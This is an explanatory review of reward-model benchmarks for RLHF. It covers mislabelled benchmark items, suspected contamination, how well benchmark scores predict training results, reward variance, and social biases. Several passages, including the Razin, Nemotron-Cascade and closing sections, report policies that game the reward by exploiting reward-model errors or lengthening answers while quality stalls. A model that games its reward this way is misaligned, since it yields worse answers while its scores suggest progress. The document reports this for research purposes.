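Land and Bikel found a way to identify the labels most in need of checking without rereading every item. Better models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker models do, so a label is suspect if the best models reject it while weaker models accept it about half the time. Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks they examined.

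Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse human exams. The probability that a model of ability $\theta$ agrees with an item's label is

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply agreement changes with ability ($a$ no longer stands for accuracy). The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The floor $c$ is the agreement of very weak models, which may be guessing, and the ceiling $d$ is the agreement of arbitrarily strong models. If the label is correct, $d$ should be close to 1 even for a hard item.

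Land and Bikel proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four were preference benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), and three were multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.
2. They removed 1,822 items that couldn't separate strong models from weak ones, mostly because every general model gave the same answer.
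3. They estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models tended to agree with the label more often.
4. With the abilities fixed, they fitted the curve to each remaining item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted the responses better.

With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls as ability rises, which is the pattern a wrong label should produce. Comparing the two fits also distinguishes wrong labels from hard questions, where agreement is low among weak models but rises among the strongest.

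The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those tested. To check them, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 each item with other models' arguments for and against the label. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. When they left out the subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong according to GPT-5.4.

A much simpler method did almost as well. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label gave 91.5% precision for the top 200. A benchmark builder could start with this method, since most of the information comes from strong models rejecting the label. When Land and Bikel halved the panel of models, the full method's precision on the 100 most suspicious labels fell only from 98% to 97%, but it dropped to 71% with seven models.

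### Which subsets have the most suspect labels

| Subset | Items flagged | Share of items tested |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | 112 | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 23 | 21% |
| RM-Bench, easy chat | 43 | 15% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 14 | 14% |
| RewardBench, chat | 26 | 13% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 42 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 13 | 9% |
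| RewardBench 2, Safety | 24 | 7% |
| RM-Bench, hard maths | 35 | 3% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 4 | Under 1% |

Labels from automatic checks are not reliably cleaner than labels from judges. A program labelled the precise-instruction items and people read every one, but the rate of suspect labels is twice as high there as in Factuality, where two LLM judges supplied the labels. One explanation is that strong models' choices often differ from labels set by a rule that rewards a single narrow feature. In some of these items the label is right, and the models chose a more fluent answer that broke the constraint.

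Land and Bikel traced the errors to three causes. The most common is labelling an answer as better because it fits the rule used to construct the pair, even if it is the worse answer. RM-Bench's hard chat items, for example, pair a short correct answer with a long one that contains a factual error. One prompt asks for a program to find the elements common to two arrays. The answer labelled as better restates the task in a sentence and contains no code, while the rejected answer includes a working program.

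Older GPT-4 labels fall into the same group. One RewardBench prompt asks about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 gave the higher rating to a list of 13 points, including one that says women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The rejected answer was shorter and accurate. Under a stricter threshold, 8 of the 45 hardest pairs with GPT-4 ratings in RewardBench (18%) were suspect, compared with 4 to 7% of the LLMBar trick questions. The rate is uncertain with only 45 pairs, but it suggests that GPT-4's labels were least reliable on close pairs.

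The second cause of wrong labels is that benchmarks inherit errors from earlier datasets. JudgeBench includes a physics question about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the question was converted to ten options for an earlier test, MMLU-Pro, 198.7 was marked as correct. JudgeBench copied the question with its answer key, so both answers in its pair are wrong, but one is labelled correct. In RM-Bench, a mistake in one original pair carries over to all its style variants.

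The remaining errors come from items with no single best answer. One pair is two reasonable slogans for an environmental charity, and another is two Rust functions with identical code. Land and Bikel think such pairs may still be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark, each one raises or lowers a model's score arbitrarily.

The curve-fitting also misses some wrong labels. Land and Bikel had removed 27 items in the second step because every general model rejected the label. They read these items and judged 22 mislabelled and 5 subjective. Fifteen of the 27 were hard chat items from RM-Bench, including a one-sentence recipe for escargot.

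### The limits of GPT-5.4 as the checker

The 81% and 95% figures depend on GPT-5.4's verdicts, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without it and got almost the same ranking, so its own responses didn't drive the result. But strong models may have the same biases, in which case the flagging and the check would make the same mistake. This seems especially likely on RM-Bench's hard chat items, which test whether a model prefers a detailed answer with an error to a plain correct one. Some of the 32% may be correct labels that most of the panel disagreed with because of this weakness.

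Human review reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Land and Bikel read the 522 items above the stricter threshold that weren't from GPQA, a test written by scientists. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes accepted a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate. In one precise-instruction item, the answer had to include at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. None of the four answers had enough. The chosen answer had seven, and one of the rejected answers had eight. GPT-5.4 still accepted the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

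The method can also flag a correct label. Land and Bikel treated all GPQA labels as correct, because only specialists can check them, and the method still flagged 6 of 165. These appear to be questions where weak models guess and strong models agree on a convincing wrong option. That produces the same pattern as a wrong label, so Land and Bikel recommend reviewing flagged items rather than treating the flags as corrections.

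### Contamination and the Skywork model

Wrong labels can also be used to look for contamination, because a model that had never seen a benchmark should not be especially likely to repeat its mistakes. Five of the six reward models agreed with the labels of suspect preference items about as often as the general models did, typically 38% of the time. The sixth, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, which topped the 2025 RewardBench 2 table, agreed with 78% of them.

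Skywork had dealt with contamination before, when it removed pairs that overlapped with RewardBench from its earlier dataset of 80,000 pairs and released a second version. The V2 project began with that cleaned version but also drew on a pool of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Benchmark prompts and answers come from many of the same sources, so some overlap could have returned by accident.

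Land and Bikel consider a second explanation equally plausible. Developers may have created later preference data with public benchmarks in mind, or kept the versions of a model that scored best on them. The model would then fit the benchmarks' patterns, including their mistakes, without having trained on their items.

They also accept that a model can share a benchmark's labelling rule for other reasons. Nearly three quarters of the suspect preference items above the stricter threshold come from RM-Bench, where the label often favours a short answer over a long, well-formatted one. A reward model trained to ignore length and formatting would agree with many of those labels without having seen them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists resistance to stylistic bias among its aims, so this explanation deserves as much weight as the other two.

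Skywork hasn't released the V2 training data, so outsiders can't search it for the suspect items. New pairs built by RM-Bench's method would help, because a model that had memorised the old labels would lose its advantage on them, while one that ignores style would keep it.

The effect on a benchmark score is probably small but could change a ranking. If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that agrees with 78% of the wrong labels instead of 38% scores 2 points higher. That equals the Skywork model's lead on RewardBench 2. However, the 78% figure comes mostly from RM-Bench, and the rate on RewardBench 2 may be different.

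### Wrong labels in human data

Human labels contain errors too. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For each of its 8,552 test pairs, they found the 15 most similar conversations. They then gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, one of these as an example and measured how much this changed the probability it assigned to the human choice. They sent the 450 pairs with the most unusual changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with the similar conversation that contradicted it most.

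Gemini judged 191 labels wrong. Song and colleagues repeated the check with Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 of these errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how bad a label had to be before they called it wrong, so the error count depends heavily on how strict the standard is.

The audit also missed many labels that Gemini would have marked as wrong. Gemini marked the label as wrong on 31.5% of the flagged pairs, but also on 18.4% of pairs picked at random. A model's estimated accuracy depends heavily on how many labels are wrong. One model that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF scored 68.5% on the test set. If only the 191 confirmed labels are wrong, about 2% of the total, the earlier formula gives a true accuracy of 69%, close to the 69.2% the model scored after they repaired the test set. If 18.4%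 are wrong, the estimate is 79%.

Three chat models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73 to 83% of the 191 confirmed errors and 87 to 95% of the 38 unanimous ones. On those pairs, the benchmark probably penalises models for preferring the better answer. However, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the checkers may share assumptions that people do not. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between HH-RLHF's annotators, which matches how often the chat models agreed with the labels. Some of the supposed errors may therefore be differences of opinion.

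Song and colleagues found clearer mistakes in HelpSteer2's human ratings. They used the same kind of measurement to select 70 suspicious pairs, in which an answer with the top rating of 4 closely resembled one rated 0 or 1. Gemini found a contradiction in 18 of them, compared with 4 of 70 pairs from outside the selection. Faults in the top-rated answers included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-formatted text swayed the raters, a common failing of LLM judges too.

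## Judging whether a benchmark score predicts training results

Developers consult a benchmark to find out which reward model will give them better answers. To check whether the scores predict this, researchers use each of many reward models to select answers or train a policy, then compare the quality of the results with the benchmark scores. If the two agree closely, developers can choose a reward model from the leaderboard without running such experiments themselves. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, whereas each of their training runs took two days on 16 GPUs.

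### Selecting answers with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues first tested how well reward models select answers. An early version of Tülu 3 8B, trained on written answers but not yet on preferences, generated 16 answers to each question from seven established tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. The researchers then graded the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' average results on these tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on RewardBench 2.

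The Factuality domain was the best single predictor. The Math domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures the skills they cover.

The 0.87 also depends on which model wrote the answers. The researchers tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that it hardly mattered which one a reward model picked. They chose the weaker model because its answers varied more. A developer whose model already gets most questions right will probably see a weaker relationship.

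*PRMB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for counselling conversations, provides an outside check on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with Best-of-N results on these conversations, compared with 0.70 for PRMB's own scores. The reported significance levels imply that only about nine reward models were tested, too few to show that the two correlations differ. The Best-of-N results were also crude, because they measured how closely the selected replies resembled a counsellor's wording.

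### Training policies with 17 reward models

For the second experiment, Malik and colleagues trained the same early Tülu model with 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
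|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and training results by 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. A low score was still a useful warning, because the three poor reward models, which were trained on reversed labels, produced clearly worse policies.

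The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers, yet they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage between reward model and policy. The difference was small, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B descend from the same base model and differ only in later training. Changing the reward model's training prompts also lowered results, but by less. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. Still, the finding is based on five reward models and one policy, and its cause is unknown.

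A single correlation would not show most of this. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72 across the 17 runs, but it drops to 0.21 without the worst reward model. For Best-of-16 with the same reward models, the correlation is 0.92 with the worst one included and 0.87 without it. The Llama-based reward models also scored highly on RewardBench, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations, so switching to one of these benchmarks would not have helped.

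### Two experiments from 2024

Frick and colleagues had earlier asked people to judge the trained policies. They used nine reward models, all highly ranked on RewardBench, to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, a randomly drawn answer became the rejected one, and they trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

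The best policy scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, and the untrained model scored 1178. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. The policies trained with four of the nine reward models scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the untrained model.

Pairwise accuracy on the benchmark's human votes predicted these training results best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chat models had almost no correlation with them. Scoring each reward model on its weaker categories instead of its average raised the best correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

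A correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it was the highest among many combinations of metric and category. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with training results, but all nine models scored near the top of RewardBench, so a positive relationship would have been hard to detect.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, gained more control by giving up human judgement. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. Then they treated each one in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated how much of the achievable improvement the substitute delivered:

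$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is average true quality, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised with the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the true measure.

Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for Best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. Accuracy best predicted Best-of-N results when the test pairs set middling answers against poor ones, and PPO results when they set good answers against middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model increasingly has to tell good answers apart. Testing with more answers per prompt also improved the predictions, even for the same annotation budget.

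Malik and colleagues confirm that accuracy predicts performance in selection better than performance in reinforcement learning. They also show that the relationship can almost disappear among decent reward models, which a correlation across a wide range of quality doesn't reveal.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy here is pairwise accuracy with the true reward $r^*$ as the source of the labels. For a reward model $r$ and a prompt $x$, it is

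$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\operatorname{sign}(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))\big]$$

Reward variance measures how widely the scores are spread over the answers that the policy $\pi$ actually writes:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Accuracy depends only on order, and variance only on spread. In this invented example, a policy writes three answers equally often:

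| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.0003 | 0.127 |

The simplest kind of policy has one adjustable number for each answer. If we ignore the KL penalty, training changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the average score. For the good answer, this product is 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.007, with Model A, and 1/3 × 0.50, or about 0.17, with Model B. Model B therefore initially moves the policy towards the good answer 25 times as fast as Model A does, even though it ranks one pair in the wrong order.

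Multiplying Model A's scores by 25 would remove the difference, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low after rescaling if most of a reward model's range covers answers that the policy rarely writes.

Their main theorem covers language models trained in very small steps with exact gradients. If $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The result holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score.

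Two further theorems apply to the simple kind of policy in the example. The second theorem is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve it, while another that gets almost every pair wrong improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works quickly because it scores one very good answer far above the rest. The third theorem is that changing the starting policy can change which of two reward models works better.

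Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models that ordered 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate but had the lowest variance. True quality rose significantly more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate reward models.

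After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model, so it isn't evidence that accuracy does harm. The average of variance and a broader accuracy measure had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall, as the policy learned to exploit their errors.

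Low variance could explain the lineage effect if the Llama-based reward models separated Tülu's answers poorly, but Malik and colleagues' published results don't include the variances needed to check. It is less likely to explain results like Frick and colleagues', because DPO used only the order of the scores. Best-of-N also uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. In the example, Model A never selects a worse answer than Model B.

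### Errors with different consequences

Model B wrongly scored the fair answer below the poor one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that such an error can even speed up training. If a policy writes fair answers much more often than good ones, a correct reward may keep it writing fair answers for a long time, because frequent answers get larger updates. Underrating the fair answers prevents this.

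Some reward-model errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never produces. Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy to account for how harmful each error is. Across the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, the adjusted measures usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar weakness for reward models that write out their reasons. Across three benchmarks, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies they trained. A score that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.95 on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. However, the models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes it hard for accuracy to predict policy performance.

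In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models produced better policies, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always bring a better result on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts. When the reward model had 7 billion parameters, reward rose largely because the policy's answers got longer. With 72 billion parameters, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by about 3%. Developers call the pattern seen with the smaller model overoptimisation, meaning that the policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend using the degree of overoptimisation to help design benchmarks, but not as the final goal.

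Benchmarks for a narrower purpose don't necessarily predict better. Rankings from Ma and colleagues' benchmark for personalised answers had Spearman correlations of 0.26 with Best-of-N rankings and 0.37 with PPO rankings. Two older benchmarks for personalised answers had correlations of 0.14 or below.

### Social biases that accuracy misses

A reward model may also have preferences that a general benchmark never tests. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models a short context with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation, and recorded which scored higher. On gender, all five of the well-regarded reward models they examined in detail favoured the stereotype. ArmoRM did so on about two thirds of the pairs.

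An average across categories can hide opposite biases. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which predates V2, favoured the stereotype on 64% of gender pairs but the anti-stereotypical continuation on 57% of race pairs and 60% of religion pairs. These tendencies cancelled out, so its overall preference was close to zero.

Across 24 reward models and DPO policies, higher RewardBench scores correlated with less stereotyping on race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was negative (−0.37) but not statistically significant. On a separate test with male and female pronouns, RewardBench scores had almost no correlation with the size of the gender bias. The correlations for race and religion came mostly from differences between model families and disappeared within families, so a developer can't assume that the higher-scoring of two models in the same family is less biased.

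A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also end up preferring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one on 56% of pairs. This fell to about 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test whether trained policies pick up these biases.

### Competitions on disputed answers

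A fixed benchmark may contain few pairs on which two good reward models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for such pairs. Language models wrote five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and ten reward models scored them. After rescaling each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, a program compared the reward models two at a time and picked the ten answer pairs with the largest value of

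$$\big|[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)]-[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)]\big|$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two reward models' scores for the answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. The 45 possible match-ups produced 450 disputed pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each.

The ranking differed greatly from RewardBench 2's. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, the leader on RewardBench 2 in 2025, came last with 24.9%. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate this model's performance on unfamiliar material, which fits the suspicion that it had adapted to public benchmarks.

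Bias in the judge is another possible explanation. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, and Skywork had designed its V2 models to resist stylistic bias. If many of the disputed pairs contain a correct plain answer and a weaker, well-formatted one, the V2 model could lose because Claude was wrong. Human judgements of the 450 pairs would help to settle this. A low rate on disputed pairs also doesn't mean low accuracy overall, because the search leaves out the many pairs on which the reward models agree.

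### Corrupted labels and shrinking margins

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of the training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models on the result. For the smaller one, with 86 million parameters, accuracy on the unchanged test set fell as follows:

| Share of training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
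| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The average margin between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. For this model, it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why margins can shrink while accuracy holds. If 90% of labels favour answer A over answer B, the best-fitting margin between their scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Reversing a random fifth of the labels lowers A's share to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the margin to 1.05. A still scores higher, so the pair counts as correct.

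Smaller margins harm Best-of-N only if the ranking of answers also changes. In Wu's experiment, the ranking changed on 11% of test pairs when 10% of the labels were reversed, and on 20% when 30% were reversed. Wu also had the reward models pick from up to 64 answers per prompt and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were reversed. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, even though the scores the corrupted model gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

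The harm from labelling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins left most of it intact. This is worrying for GPT-4's labels, which agree with human judgements least on close pairs. In Brocai and Becker's simulation, however, mistakes on widely separated pairs did more harm. They used comparisons to rank texts rather than to train a reward model, and Wu's models were far smaller than those developers normally use, so it is unclear which result applies to a large reward model.

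### Choosing a reward model

A benchmark score is a good way to shortlist reward models for selecting answers. The score in the domain closest to the intended use deserves more weight than the average, so a developer of a mathematics tutor would look at Math before Safety. The developer can then choose among the shortlisted models by testing them on prompts from the intended use. The test needs several answers to each prompt, written by the model that will be used in practice and labelled by people or automatic checks. The developer can compare each reward model's picks with a random choice and with the best available answer. If a random choice is nearly as good as the best answer, no reward model will help much.

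For reinforcement learning, the score is more useful for ruling out poor reward models than for ranking decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's data and training settings to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The resulting reward model then descends from the same model as the policy. Its training prompts should also resemble those used in the reinforcement learning.

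Developers can measure reward variance before training, without any labels, by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt and putting the reward models' scores on a common scale. High variance is useful only if the reward model is also accurate. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, training against the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true quality.

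The most direct test, if the budget allows, is a short training run with each of two or three candidate reward models. Developers should watch whether answers grow longer, and check separately for any social bias that matters in their application. They should judge the resulting policies with human comparisons or automatic checks, because a policy can raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.
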